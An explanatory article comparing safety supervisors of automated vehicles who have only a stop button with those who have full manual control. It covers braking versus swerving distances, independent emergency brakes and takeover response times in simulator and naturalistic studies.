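# Human supervisors of automated vehicles: emergency-stop roles compared with full manual control

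## What can a human supervisor of an automated vehicle do, and from where?

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle whose hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Companies test these vehicles on public roads before anyone knows whether the software can drive without help, so they usually assign a supervisor to watch the vehicle and step in when it makes a mistake. Some supervisors sit at the steering wheel with all the ordinary controls within reach. Others sit in the passenger seat with only a button that stops the car, and some work from an office miles away.

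Human supervisors of automated vehicles spend most of their time watching, but what they can do when something goes wrong differs a great deal. A supervisor at the wheel can swerve around a cyclist or accelerate off a railway crossing, while one with a stop button can only stop the vehicle, which does not always help. However, a supervisor whose finger already rests on the button may act sooner than one whose hands are in their lap, so it is not obvious in advance which supervisor prevents more crashes.

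### Driver assistance, and automated driving under test

SAE International, an engineering body whose terms much of the industry uses, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by who performs each part of the driving and who takes over when something breaks.

A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human remains the driver and must watch the road, notice what the system misses and correct it without waiting for an alert. According to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, people who use these features are driving even with their feet off the pedals, and they must steer, brake or accelerate as needed.

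An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within its operational design domain, the conditions its designers chose, such as certain streets or daylight only. At Level 4, the ADS must also handle its own failures. If a computing module fails or the vehicle leaves its permitted conditions, the ADS has to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. That may mean stopping in the current lane or taking longer to pull onto the shoulder. At Level 3, the ADS drives, but at its limits it issues a takeover request and a human has to respond, typically with at least several seconds to do so.

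In the current edition of the same document, SAE International (2026) sums up Level 2 as driver support "with continual driver supervision necessary" and Level 4 as automated driving with "human driving not needed to mitigate risk". A Level 4 vehicle may still have a supervisor aboard because the level describes what the designers intend, and a prototype may fall short of it. SAE International states that a Level 4 design stays Level 4 on a test vehicle, even though a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary. The test driver's work, however, resembles supervision at Level 2. The errors that matter most are those the ADS does not detect, since it issues no takeover request for them and the supervisor must spot them unaided.

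Reporting on the subject sometimes confuses a system's level of automation with where its supervisor sits. McDee (2025), in *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*, wrote that Tesla's system qualified as a higher level of automation once the company moved its supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat. Under SAE International's definitions, the level depends on what the designers intend the system to do, so moving the supervisor does not change it. The move did change what the supervisor can do about a mistake.

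The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme, publishes voluntary best practices. For tests of Level 4 and Level 5 systems, AVSC (2019) gave the safety driver a single responsibility, the safe operation of the vehicle, which it divided into anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs. AVSC also noted that the job gets harder as the software improves, because errors become rarer and the safety driver has to stay alert through longer stretches with nothing to correct.

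### From a stop button to hands on the wheel

A supervisor in the passenger seat with a stop button has the narrowest authority. Tesla used this arrangement when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in late June 2025. McDee describes the safety monitor (Tesla's term) as sitting with a finger on a kill switch. Such a supervisor can only order a stop, and what follows depends on the design. SAE International describes a comparable control for passengers, an emergency stop lever in a vehicle that has no provision for a human driver. When somebody pulls it, the ADS either reaches a minimal risk condition, for instance on an adjacent shoulder, or simply stops in its path. In that design the software determines where the vehicle stops, which is a real limitation if it has misread the scene. A button that acts directly on the brakes would avoid this dependence on the software, but the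 vehicle would not pull over.

A second brake pedal on the passenger's side, as in a driving instructor's car, lets the supervisor control how hard the vehicle slows. The supervisor can brake lightly and then release the pedal, whereas a stop button brings the vehicle to a full stop. The pedal doesn't let the supervisor steer, so the vehicle's path still depends on the ADS. Driving schools have used dual brakes for decades, but a well-documented and dated example from a robotaxi fleet is much harder to find, so any judgment of the pedal's merits there has to rest largely on analogy.

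Many low-speed shuttles have no steering wheel or pedals. An attendant rides aboard within reach of a stop button and has a hand-held controller, similar to a video game controller, for driving the shuttle manually. The shuttle that began carrying the public in downtown Las Vegas in November 2017 had such an attendant. The controller offers more control than a brake pedal because it also steers and accelerates the shuttle. But the attendant must have it in hand and switch the shuttle to manual operation before using it, and may be standing and talking to a passenger when control is needed.

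A safety driver in the driver's seat has the wheel, the pedals and the gear selector. The driver's hands are often free while the ADS drives. The Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a safety driver in this position. AVSC's guidance assumes a driver in this seat. It adopts a definition that says a test driver must be able to respond to unexpected behaviour by braking, accelerating, steering and selecting gears with the controls in the vehicle. By that definition, a passenger-seat monitor with only a stop button is not a test driver. SAE International (2020) later worked AVSC's content into its recommended practice for road tests.

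Finally, the safety driver may keep both hands on the wheel. The seat and controls are the same, so this adds no authority and only shortens the driver's reach. Tesla told owners to drive this way when it released its Level 2 Autosteer feature in October 2015, although an instruction is poor evidence of what drivers did. AVSC's guidance for test fleets is looser. It recommends some form of driver monitoring, with real-time warnings that may cover alertness, gaze, head position and "hands near (or on) the wheel", but does not choose between hands near the wheel and hands on it.

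### Supervisors outside the vehicle

Two remote jobs with similar names need separating. In remote driving, as SAE International defines it, a person at a distance performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. In remote assistance the ADS goes on driving, and the person supplies information or advice: a path around roadworks, or confirmation that the object in the lane is an empty bag. AVSC (2023) describes assistance as guidance without direct control, which a vehicle can request when it meets circumstances beyond its design. An assistant who waits for a request is badly placed to prevent an imminent crash, because the dangerous case is the one in which the vehicle has not registered any trouble. (AVSC (2026) has since issued guidance on how to train these assistants and design their interfaces.)

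Both jobs exist in current fleets. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, a Tesla operator was remotely recovering a car from a dead-end road in Houston in May 2026 when it hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Waymo wrote to a US senator in February 2026 that it had not used remote driving, and that its staff give guidance which the ADS can accept or reject. Definitions of remote driving also vary. BSI (2023), the British standards body, includes people who only monitor the road from beyond line of sight so that they can make immediate, safety-critical interventions.

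### Commands, nearness and workload

When a company moves its supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, at least three things can change at once. The supervisor can no longer give the vehicle some commands, and their hands and feet are nearer to one control and far from the others. The rest of the job may also change, including who talks to the passengers, who logs faults, and whether a colleague is aboard.

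A supervisor's authority, readiness to act and attention can vary independently, so they don't fit on one scale from "little control" to "much control". A monitor with a thumb on a stop button has less authority than a safety driver with folded arms, but is readier to use it. Two safety drivers in identical cars can differ in attention if one of them also types notes. AVSC recommends a crew of at least two in early testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety while a co-driver helps to monitor systems and surroundings. It also bars the driver from using personal electronic devices. Its baseline for breaks is 15 minutes for every two hours of automated operation, adjusted for the difficulty of the route and the maturity of the software. These figures are consensus guidance based on developers' experience and research on human limitations, and AVSC conceded that no definitive body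 of research exists on shift limits for test drivers.

Differences between fleets make it hard to isolate the effect of a supervisor's controls. Suppose a fleet with passenger-seat monitors has more crashes per mile than one with safety drivers. The cause may be the stop button, the monitors' other duties, different streets or worse software. A clean test would hold the software, hazards and workload constant and change only the commands available to the supervisor. No published study seems to have compared a stop button with full manual control in this way, so the comparison has to rely on indirect evidence about one factor at a time.

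### Four links between a hazard and a safe outcome

To combine such evidence it helps to break an intervention into steps. Take a situation in which the ADS is about to cause or fail to avoid a crash, and in which a crash will follow unless the supervisor acts. The supervisor prevents it only if four things happen:

- the supervisor *notices* the hazard;
- having noticed, the supervisor *decides* to act, and does not wait for the ADS to sort it out;
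- having decided, the supervisor acts *in time*, meaning while some manoeuvre within the vehicle's physical limits would still avoid the crash;
- the action is *sufficient*, meaning that the command actually given, with the controls actually available, does avoid it.

The effectiveness of the supervisor is then the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

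P(crash avoided) = P(notices) × P(decides | notices) × P(in time | notices, decides) × P(sufficient | notices, decides, in time)

Here, a supervisor acts "in time" if the vehicle could still have avoided the hazard, regardless of which controls the supervisor has. If a stop command comes too late for the car to halt, but a swerve at the same moment would have worked, the supervisor acted in time but the action was insufficient. Under this definition, control authority mostly affects the fourth link. Hand position mainly affects the third, and workload mainly affects the first two.

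Some invented numbers show how the chain behaves. Let a supervisor notice 90% of hazards, decide to act on 90% of those, act in time in 80% of the remaining cases, and give a sufficient command in 70%. Then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.45

The supervisor prevents fewer than half of the crashes, even though each link looks respectable on its own. Perfect attention would raise the share prevented only to 0.50. If the supervisor also always decided to act and was never late, the share would reach only 0.70, because the product can never exceed its smallest factor and the supervisor's only command is the wrong one for three hazards in ten. A company that buys better eye-tracking for its supervisors therefore cannot raise the share above 0.70 unless it also gives them other commands.

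The same arithmetic applies to a supervisor with full control. Suppose the wheel and pedals raise the fourth link from 0.7 to 0.9, but other duties distract the supervisor and lower the first link from 0.9 to 0.7. The product is again 0.45, so the added controls bring no improvement. If the supervisor had stayed attentive, the product would have risen to 0.58.

AVSC's recommendations can be read as ways to improve particular steps in a driver's intervention. Breaks and gaze warnings are meant to help the driver notice a problem. Classroom teaching about the sensors' weaknesses and a list of known faults before each trip should make the driver quicker to distrust the software and act. Keeping hands near the wheel saves time, and practising evasive manoeuvres on a closed course makes the driver's action more likely to work. AVSC did not publish measurements of how much any of these recommendations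 helps.

The chain has two limitations. Its probabilities are conditional, so figures from unrelated experiments shouldn't be multiplied as if they described one person in one situation. For example, a study in which an alarm sounds before each hazard leaves most of the first link untested. The chain also scores every outcome as either a crash or no crash, so a stop command that reduces a 40 mph collision to 10 mph counts as a failure even though it makes the collision less severe.

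The chain does not cover unneeded interventions, because it begins with a hazard that the ADS would not have resolved. A supervisor who presses stop at every doubt would score very well on the second link. If the software makes one dangerous error in 10,000 miles and this supervisor stops the car needlessly once every 500 miles, there are twenty needless stops for each real emergency, and each leaves a stationary vehicle where other drivers may not expect it. Taking full control can also be dangerous, and SAE International allows a Level 4 system to delay handing over to a human who asks to drive, for instance in the middle of a tight curve, to prevent a hazardous transition. These risks need to be assessed separately, because a comparison of supervisors that counts only the crashes they prevented will favour whoever intervenes most.

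## Which hazards can a stop command resolve, and which need steering or acceleration?

Even a supervisor who notices a hazard and acts in time needs a command that can resolve it. A stop is enough for an object in the road ahead if the car can stop before reaching it. Stopping distance is irrelevant for some other hazards, because the car is already stationary or the danger is moving towards it.

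### Stopping short of an object, or steering around it

The distance a car needs to stop is

d_stop = v × t + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed in metres per second, t is the delay in seconds between the moment the hazard becomes apparent and the moment the car starts to respond, and a is the braking deceleration in metres per second squared. The first term is the distance the car covers at full speed during the delay. The second is the braking distance: the car takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its original speed over that time.

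The distance it needs to steer around the object is roughly

d_steer = v × t + v × √(2y/a_lat)

where y is the sideways shift in metres that clears the object and a_lat is the sideways (lateral) acceleration. A car that accelerates sideways for T seconds moves ½ × a_lat × T² to the side, so a shift of y takes √(2y/a_lat) seconds, and the car keeps moving forward at speed v throughout.

This example assumes a response delay of 1.5 s, although measured response times vary a good deal. The car brakes at 7 m/s², the maximum used in the simulations in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023). It needs to shift 2 m sideways, which takes 1 s at a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s².

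| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to steer around |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 26 m | 28 m |
| 40 mph | 50 m | 45 m |
| 65 mph | 104 m | 73 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while steering distance grows in proportion to speed, so above a certain speed a car needs less distance to steer around an obstacle than to stop. The two distances are equal when v = 2a × √(2y/a_lat), which here gives 14 m/s, or 31 mph. Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues, in *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving* (2014), derived the same formula for a system that brakes or swerves by itself at the last possible moment. They assumed stronger braking (9.81 m/s²), a sharper swerve (7 m/s²) and a shift of a whole lane (3.6 m), and got a crossover speed of 71.6 km/h, about 44 mph. In their formula, v is the closing speed, the difference between the car's speed and that of the vehicle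 ahead. A car doing 65 mph behind a lorry doing 45 mph is closing at 20 mph, so braking is the better choice.

The difference is more useful for comparing supervisors when expressed in seconds. At 40 mph, a car covers the 5 m difference in about 0.3 s, so a monitor with a finger on a stop button does as well as a safety driver who swerves if the monitor acts 0.3 s sooner. At 65 mph, the monitor would have to act 1.1 s sooner. At 25 mph, the monitor could act 0.2 s later than the safety driver swerves and still do as well, but a safety driver can also brake, so steering adds no advantage against an object ahead at that speed.

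### What the simple model leaves out

The steering formula underestimates the distance a swerve needs because it leaves out the time to straighten up. After one second, the car in the example has moved 2 m to the side and is still moving sideways at 4 m/s. If it straightens up with the same lateral acceleration, it needs another second and ends up 4 m from where it started, which is more than the width of most lanes. To finish exactly 2 m across, the driver has to start straightening up halfway, and the shift takes 2√(y/a_lat), or 1.4 s. The steering distance at 40 mph then rises from 45 m to 52 m, slightly more than the distance to stop, and the crossover speed rises from 31 mph to 44 mph.

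Steering systems also respond late. Ackermann and colleagues allowed 0.1 s for this delay in their steering time, which alone would raise the crossover in the example from 31 to 34 mph. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) describes experiments at 65 km/h with a car that could turn either by steering or by braking its wheels individually. The car moved aside noticeably later when it steered, mainly because the steering system lagged.

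Braking and turning share the tyres' limited grip. As a rough rule, the square of the braking deceleration plus the square of the lateral acceleration cannot exceed the square of the maximum acceleration the road allows. Dry asphalt allows about 9.8 m/s², enough to combine the example's 7 m/s² of braking with its 4 m/s² swerve (√(49 + 16) is about 8.1), so a skilled driver could do both at once. On a wet road that allows 5 m/s², a 4 m/s² swerve leaves only 3 m/s² for braking, and full braking leaves no grip for swerving.

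Swerving also requires a free lane. At the last moment when braking would still work, the system designed by Ackermann and colleagues has to forecast whether the next lane will be free at the last moment to steer. In one of their simulations, a car at 100 km/h closes on another doing 25 km/h while a third approaches from behind in the next lane at 120 km/h. The system waits and swerves at the last moment. When the third car is doing 150 km/h, the system instead brakes 1.2 s earlier, although the lane is still free at that point. A safety driver has to make the same forecast from a glance in the mirror.

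Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, took several of these complications into account. They simulated complete lane changes by a compact car, straightening up included, at speeds from 10 to 120 km/h:

- Below 30 km/h (19 mph) braking needed less room.
- Between 30 and 60 km/h the better manoeuvre depended on how far the car had to move aside.
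- Against a stationary car squarely ahead, steering pulled ahead at 60 km/h (37 mph), but only just: the last chance to steer came 16.8 m before the obstacle and the last chance to brake 18.2 m before it.
- Against a pedestrian running across the road, steering failed at every speed, while full braking prevented the collision up to 40 km/h.

These limits apply to a well-executed manoeuvre, and a surprised supervisor would do worse. The simulated car could reach a lateral acceleration of 10 m/s², the steering inputs were what the paper describes as feasible for skilled drivers, and timing began only when the driver touched the wheel or the brake pedal.

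Drivers also tend to brake rather than steer, even when steering, alone or combined with braking, would be the better way to avoid an obstacle. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) summarises this finding from Adams and Place's (1994) survey of track tests, simulator experiments and accident data. Drivers steered more readily at higher speeds and shorter distances. The safety driver's advantage over a stop button is therefore probably smaller than the distances above suggest.

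By these estimates, swerving becomes more effective than braking for avoiding a stationary object somewhere between 30 and 45 mph. On most city streets, a prompt, hard stop therefore deals with an object ahead about as well as a swerve does. On a motorway, swerving works better, at least when the object is stationary and the next lane is free.

### A late stop still helps, if it is a hard one

Suppose the car is doing 40 mph and the object is 45 m away when it becomes apparent. This is about the limit for a swerve, and 5 m too close for a stop. The car covers 27 m during the delay and has 18 m left in which to brake. It hits the object at a speed v_i given by

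v_i² = v² − 2a × (D − v × t)

where D is the distance to the object at the start. Hard braking at 7 m/s² cuts the impact speed to about 18 mph. A gentle stop at 3 m/s² cuts it only to about 32 mph. Since the energy of a moving car grows with the square of its speed, the hard stop removes four-fifths of the energy and the gentle one a third.

A delay in the stop command can raise the impact speed about as much as gentle braking does. If the command takes an extra half second to reach the brakes, the car travels half of the remaining 18 m at full speed, and even with hard braking after that, it hits at 31 mph.

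Esquer and colleagues point out that braking always makes a collision less severe than doing nothing would, whereas an evasive manoeuvre may not slow the car at all. A supervisor who swerves too late may hit the object, or something next to it, at full speed.

Much therefore depends on what the button triggers, and the published guidance on stop buttons mostly concerns passengers. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), an interim paper from an industry group, recommends that the vehicle first look for an immediately available place to stop outside the traffic lanes. If it finds none, it should make a controlled stop in its own path, where it could wait with its hazard lights on until, for instance, the fleet operator allows it to continue. The consortium is concerned that a passenger might otherwise stop the car in the middle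 of fast traffic. To discourage misuse, it suggests that designers consider a button that needs two separate motions.

This makes sense for a fire in the cabin, one of the consortium's own examples. But a supervisor who has just seen a child step into the road needs full braking from a single press, so the passengers' button would be a poor design for a company's monitors.

AVSC also wants passengers in driverless fleets to have an emergency stop, a call function or both. ANSI (2020), the American standards institute, reports that AVSC's executive director compared the stop button to the one in a lift, whose riders do not control the lift but know they can stop it and ask for help. The comparison is limited because a stopped lift is fairly safe, while a car stopped in a traffic lane may not be.

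Designers could also compromise between gentle and hard braking. The system in *Multi-level decision framework* first brakes at 4 m/s², then increases to 7 m/s² only when the gap has shrunk to the minimum for a safe stop. In one simulated case, the car was travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph), 60 m behind a slower vehicle that braked suddenly, and it stopped 4.1 m short of that vehicle. Staged braking lowers the risk that an abrupt stop will injure passengers or drivers behind. But it requires an accurate measurement of the gap, which may not be available when the supervisor presses the button because the software has missed the object. A second brake pedal avoids this problem because the supervisor decides how hard to press.

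### Sorting hazards by the command that resolves them

An object ahead is the hazard that engineers have studied most, and it is also the one that suits a stop command best. The picture changes with other hazards:

| Hazard | Command that resolves it | Effect of a stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Object ahead | Braking; at higher speeds, steering as well | Often enough, and softens the impact if late |
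| Drift out of the lane | Steering | Enough at low speed only |
| Vehicle coming head-on in the car's own lane | Steering | Softens the impact |
| Vehicle approaching the car while it stands still | Moving off, forwards or backwards | None |
| Car standing on a railway crossing | Moving off | None |
| Car reversing into an object | Braking | Usually enough, if prompt |

The faster a car is going, the further it drifts before a stop command can halt it. Take a hypothetical car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, with 0.9 m to spare on each side, that veers off by one degree and continues in a straight line. With the same delay and hard braking as before, it drifts 0.45 m before it stops from 25 mph, 0.87 m from 40 mph and 1.8 m from 65 mph. It stays in its lane at the two lower speeds, which are typical of city driving, but from 65 mph, a motorway speed, it stops with half its width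 in the next lane, where there may be another vehicle. A small steering correction would have been enough in every case. If the ADS kept steering the wrong way during braking, the car would end up even further out.

A head-on approach is even harder to resolve by stopping, because a stationary car is still in the oncoming vehicle's path. Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues (2024) used this hazard to force drivers to steer in a simulator study of steering assistance, *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm*. The participant's car was travelling at 90 km/h on a two-way road when a motorcycle, hidden behind an oncoming car, suddenly pulled out to overtake and came straight at it. The driver had to move towards the edge of the lane but stay on the road, because leaving the road also counted as an accident.

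A stop command does not help when the car is already stationary and needs to move. Another vehicle may be about to hit it, as when a lorry backed into a stationary shuttle in Las Vegas in 2017, or it may have stopped on a railway crossing. If the car must move 10 m to be clear and accelerates at 2 m/s², the move takes about 3.2 s. With the 1.5 s delay, a safety driver therefore needs about 4.7 s of warning. A supervisor who has only a stop button depends on the software or a remote operator to move the car.

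A stop command may itself strand a car on a railway crossing. If a monitor presses the button just as the car reaches the rails and it stops on them, a rule that it must wait for permission to move keeps it there. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium left open whether passengers should be able to cancel an emergency stop. The railway crossing is a strong argument for letting supervisors do so.

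Tsui (2026), in *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*, reports that Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, relies on touchscreen controls when someone has to drive it in an emergency. Such controls could get a stranded car off a crossing, but it is much harder to imagine anyone using them to swerve at 40 mph. Even a steering wheel within reach does not guarantee that someone can steer. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* relays a report that the software in Tesla's unsupervised Model Y robotaxis ignores a passenger who pulls on the wheel. If a company left such a lockout on with a monitor aboard, the monitor could not steer the car by reaching across to the wheel.

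Of the hazards listed, reversing is the best suited to a stop button. A car reversing at 3 mph needs about 2.1 m to stop, including 2 m travelled during the delay before braking. The stopping distance depends far more on the supervisor's speed than on the strength of the brakes, so having a finger already on the button is a real advantage. The supervisor has to be looking backwards, or at a camera image, to see the object.

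### Buttons that depend on the software, and brakes that do not

This section has so far assumed that the stop button works, which depends on where its signal goes. In the design that is simplest to add to an existing vehicle, the button sends a message to the ADS computer, which plans a stop and commands the brakes. If the computer has frozen, the message has no effect. If the computer is running but has misinterpreted the scene, it may stop badly, for example by pulling over into a space occupied by a cyclist.

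This dependence is easy to miss in testing. If the button fails only once in 1,000 presses while the software is working properly, but a frozen computer causes one real emergency in ten, the button would fail in about one emergency in ten. A technician who presses it in the depot every morning would never discover this, because the computer is working each time.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic safety, rates a hazard partly by its controllability, meaning how well the people involved can still avert the harm. A fully autonomous vehicle may have no controllability. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) asked how much credit its designers could then take for a "big red button". A button that fails together with the software surely deserves very little credit.

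A second program can deal with part of the problem. In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019) built a program that switches from the normal planning software to a separate fallback routine when, for instance, a system fails. The routine then brings the vehicle to a safe position. They verified the program's logic mathematically. But the software doesn't recognize a misread scene as a failure, so a human supervisor is needed in those cases.

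Research vehicles often have a hardware stop as well as a software one. *OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a small self-driving vehicle whose experimenter holds a dead man's handle, a type of trigger, at all times. Letting go opens a relay that cuts power to the drive motor, whatever the software is doing. The software stop can shut the vehicle down more gracefully, but only while all the low-level systems work. *ZeloS* (2025) describes a vehicle whose drive modules stop it if messages from the main computer fail to arrive in time. A person can also use a switch on the vehicle or a radio to trigger a separate circuit that removes torque from the motors.

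Removing power does not necessarily brake the car, though. *Autonomous Electric Race Car Design* (2017) describes a car with a button next to the driver's seat that reliably ends automated driving by disconnecting all the actuators (the motors that work the controls). Someone then has to press the brake pedal. This is fine for a person in the driver's seat, who in this car could also overpower the automation's steering and braking at any time. The designers found that the best way for the driver to stop the system was to turn the steering wheel, which in their car also triggered emergency braking. For a monitor in the passenger seat, a button that only switched off the automation would be dangerous because it would leave nobody driving.

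What such a monitor needs is an independent brake. The most detailed public description comes from Formula Student, an engineering competition in which university teams race cars with no driver aboard. Stollberger and Gebhardt (2020), in *EBS Reference Guide 2020/21*, explain how to build an emergency brake to its rules:

- The energy for braking is already in store, for instance in springs or a tank of compressed air, and the system must release it without electrical power. In one design springs push the brakes on and air pressure holds them off, so a leak stops the car.
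- The circuit that triggers the brake consists of simple logic gates and contains no processor or program. The relay of the remote stop control sits directly in this circuit.
- A monitoring computer has to keep sending a regular signal. If it freezes, the signal ceases, the circuit opens and the brakes come on.
- A second, identical system takes over if the first one fails. The two share only their connection to the car's own brakes.

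An ordinary car can have something similar. According to the manufacturer, VEHICO's *Fail-safe emergency brake actuator* sits in front of the driver's seat and presses the brake pedal with its own stored energy, even if the vehicle loses power. For lorries, *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) notes that European rules already require completely redundant ways of braking smoothly to a stop, so an independent stop control would have a second brake to act on. Robotaxi companies seem to publish far less about their stop buttons. Motional (2021) describes the "red button" in its driverless vehicles as an emergency shutoff that may take the form of a switch or other control, but doesn't specify whether it works through the software.

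An independent brake works even when the computer has frozen or has not detected the object, but it can't pull the vehicle over or keep it from stopping on the rails. It makes a stop command more dependable, but because it adds no steering, it doesn't make stopping the right response to any more of the hazards in the table. With both kinds of stop fitted, the supervisor can choose between them but has little time to do so.

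An emergency brake is also rarely used, so a fault can go unnoticed until someone needs it. Stollberger and Gebhardt therefore have the car test itself before every start. It stops the regular signal to see whether the circuit opens, then disables each of the two braking systems in turn and checks that the other still builds up pressure. *Winning Through Simplicity* (2024) reports a similar start-up check, tried on a simulated model of the team's own brake. The check found every single-component failure in the model and most combinations of up to three, but there were too many combinations to test them all. In *Ensuring The Safety of On-Road Self-Driving Car Testing*, Koopman (2018) argues that companies testing on public roads should have a written safety case showing that the safety driver is paying attention and has time to react, and that disengaging the automation works when things go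 wrong.

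## How much time does a supervisor need when the vehicle gives no warning?

The distances so far assume that the car starts to respond 1.5 s after a hazard becomes apparent. That is about right for a sudden, obvious failure, but a supervisor may take several times as long with a subtle one, because they get no warning that the automation has made a mistake.

### From seeing the hazard to moving the car

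A response without a warning has five steps:

1. The supervisor sees the hazard, such as a queue of stationary cars ahead.
2. The supervisor recognises that the automation will not deal with it.
3. The supervisor chooses an action, if the controls offer more than one.
4. The supervisor moves a hand or foot to the control and operates it.
5. The vehicle responds, after a short delay while the brakes build up force or the steering turns the wheels.

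A supervisor has to recognise that the automation will fail, a step that hardly exists in ordinary driving, where drivers know they must brake for a queue themselves. A supervisor who sees a queue ahead expects the car to brake, since it has probably done so hundreds of times. The first sign of trouble is that the car has not slowed where it usually would, and until then the supervisor can only guess whether it will brake.

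A supervisor can have very little time to react when the vehicle gives no warning. Suppose a car travelling at 40 mph normally brakes for a queue at a comfortable 2.5 m/s². It must start braking 64 m away, whereas full braking at 7 m/s² would still stop it from 23 m. The car covers the 41 m in between in 2.3 s, so the supervisor has that long to notice that the car isn't braking and apply the brakes. If the software normally brakes later and harder, at 4 m/s², the supervisor has only 1.0 s. Software that normally brakes late is therefore harder to supervise, even if it always stops in time when it works.

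*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier experimental evidence of this extra delay from Piccinini and colleagues. When adaptive cruise control failed without an alert, drivers took longer to brake than they did when driving manually, and longer still when the failure was less critical. Piccinini's team reproduced both results with a model in which drivers disregard any closing of the gap to the vehicle ahead that they would expect the automation to correct.

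Recordings from real roads suggest that supervisors compare the car's behaviour with what they would do themselves. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied owners of cars with Level 2 systems. They modelled how these drivers braked after taking over, then applied the model to 1,887 episodes in which the automation was closing on a vehicle ahead. They compared the car with the model driver on closing speed divided by the gap. For each 0.01 per second by which the car's value exceeded the model driver's, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. However, the comparison improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, so it is far from a full explanation of why people intervene.

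The danger often keeps growing after the supervisor has acted. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after the switch-off. This delay reflects how long the braking took to build up and reduce the closing speed, not the driver's reaction time, since the driver was already responding.

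### Why response times to a takeover request do not carry over

Most research on takeovers concerns Level 3 systems, which ask the driver to resume driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel.

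The review cites a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s and averaged 2.72 s. Individual drivers' times are skewed, with a minority taking far longer than average. Times also depend on circumstances such as traffic. In one reviewed experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 s in light traffic and 3.52 s in heavy traffic.

These times exclude most of what a supervisor has to do without a warning. A driver who gets a takeover request knows that something is wrong and that the automation will not deal with it. The driver may still have to look for the hazard, but does not have to decide whether to intervene. A supervisor who gets no request has to decide this from the road and the car's behaviour.

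Without a warning, there is also no obvious moment from which to measure response time. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, point out that response time to a request does not apply when drivers take over of their own accord. Their 104 participants took 2.63 s on average to respond to a request they were expecting. Ansar and Farooq multiplied this by 1.35, a correction factor from earlier work, to estimate a response time of 3.55 s for a surprised driver. This estimate accounts for surprise but is still based on responses to a request.

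Vehicle logs don't record how long a driver spends noticing a hazard and deciding what to do, so Wang and Zhou had to time events from the moment the automation switched off. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before that moment, and the median lead was only 0.08 s.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving. Takeover times were 64.7% shorter with a takeover request, which would make a response without one about 2.8 times as long. But multiplying the average takeover time of 2.72 s by 2.8 would not reliably estimate the time without a request, because the studies differed in much more than whether they used one.

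Some responses without a takeover request are faster than that average. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists an experiment in which a gust of wind pushed the car out of its lane and drivers began to correct it after 1.27 s, or 1.45 s if they were watching a film. In another, drivers responded to a sudden collision hazard ahead after 1.46 s. Response times also depend heavily on which action researchers measure. In one listed experiment with a takeover request, drivers looked back at the road within 1.4 s but took between 5.7 and 7.8 s to get their hands on the wheel.

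A gust of wind and an imminent collision are easy to notice. To measure how long people take to respond to less obvious failures, researchers have to vary the severity of the failure and keep everything else the same.

### The silent steering failures

Mole and colleagues studied unwarned takeovers in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. Twenty staff and students, aged 20 to 32, watched an automated car drive round a bend at 18 mph on a road 3 m wide. During each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error without any alert, and the car began to drift towards the edge. Participants had to keep it on the road. They rested their hands loosely on the wheel and took over by pulling a paddle behind it with a finger, so the movement was very short.

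The researchers measured severity as the time the car would take to leave the road if nobody intervened. Each participant completed 192 trials. Of the 28 failure conditions, four recurred and 24 didn't, to keep the failures from becoming predictable.

Participants responded later to milder failures, but still took over with more time in hand. If F is the time until the car would leave the road, the average results without a second task fit

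response time = 0.64 × F − 0.33 s

For the four recurring failures, this gives:

| Time until the car would leave the road | Response time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
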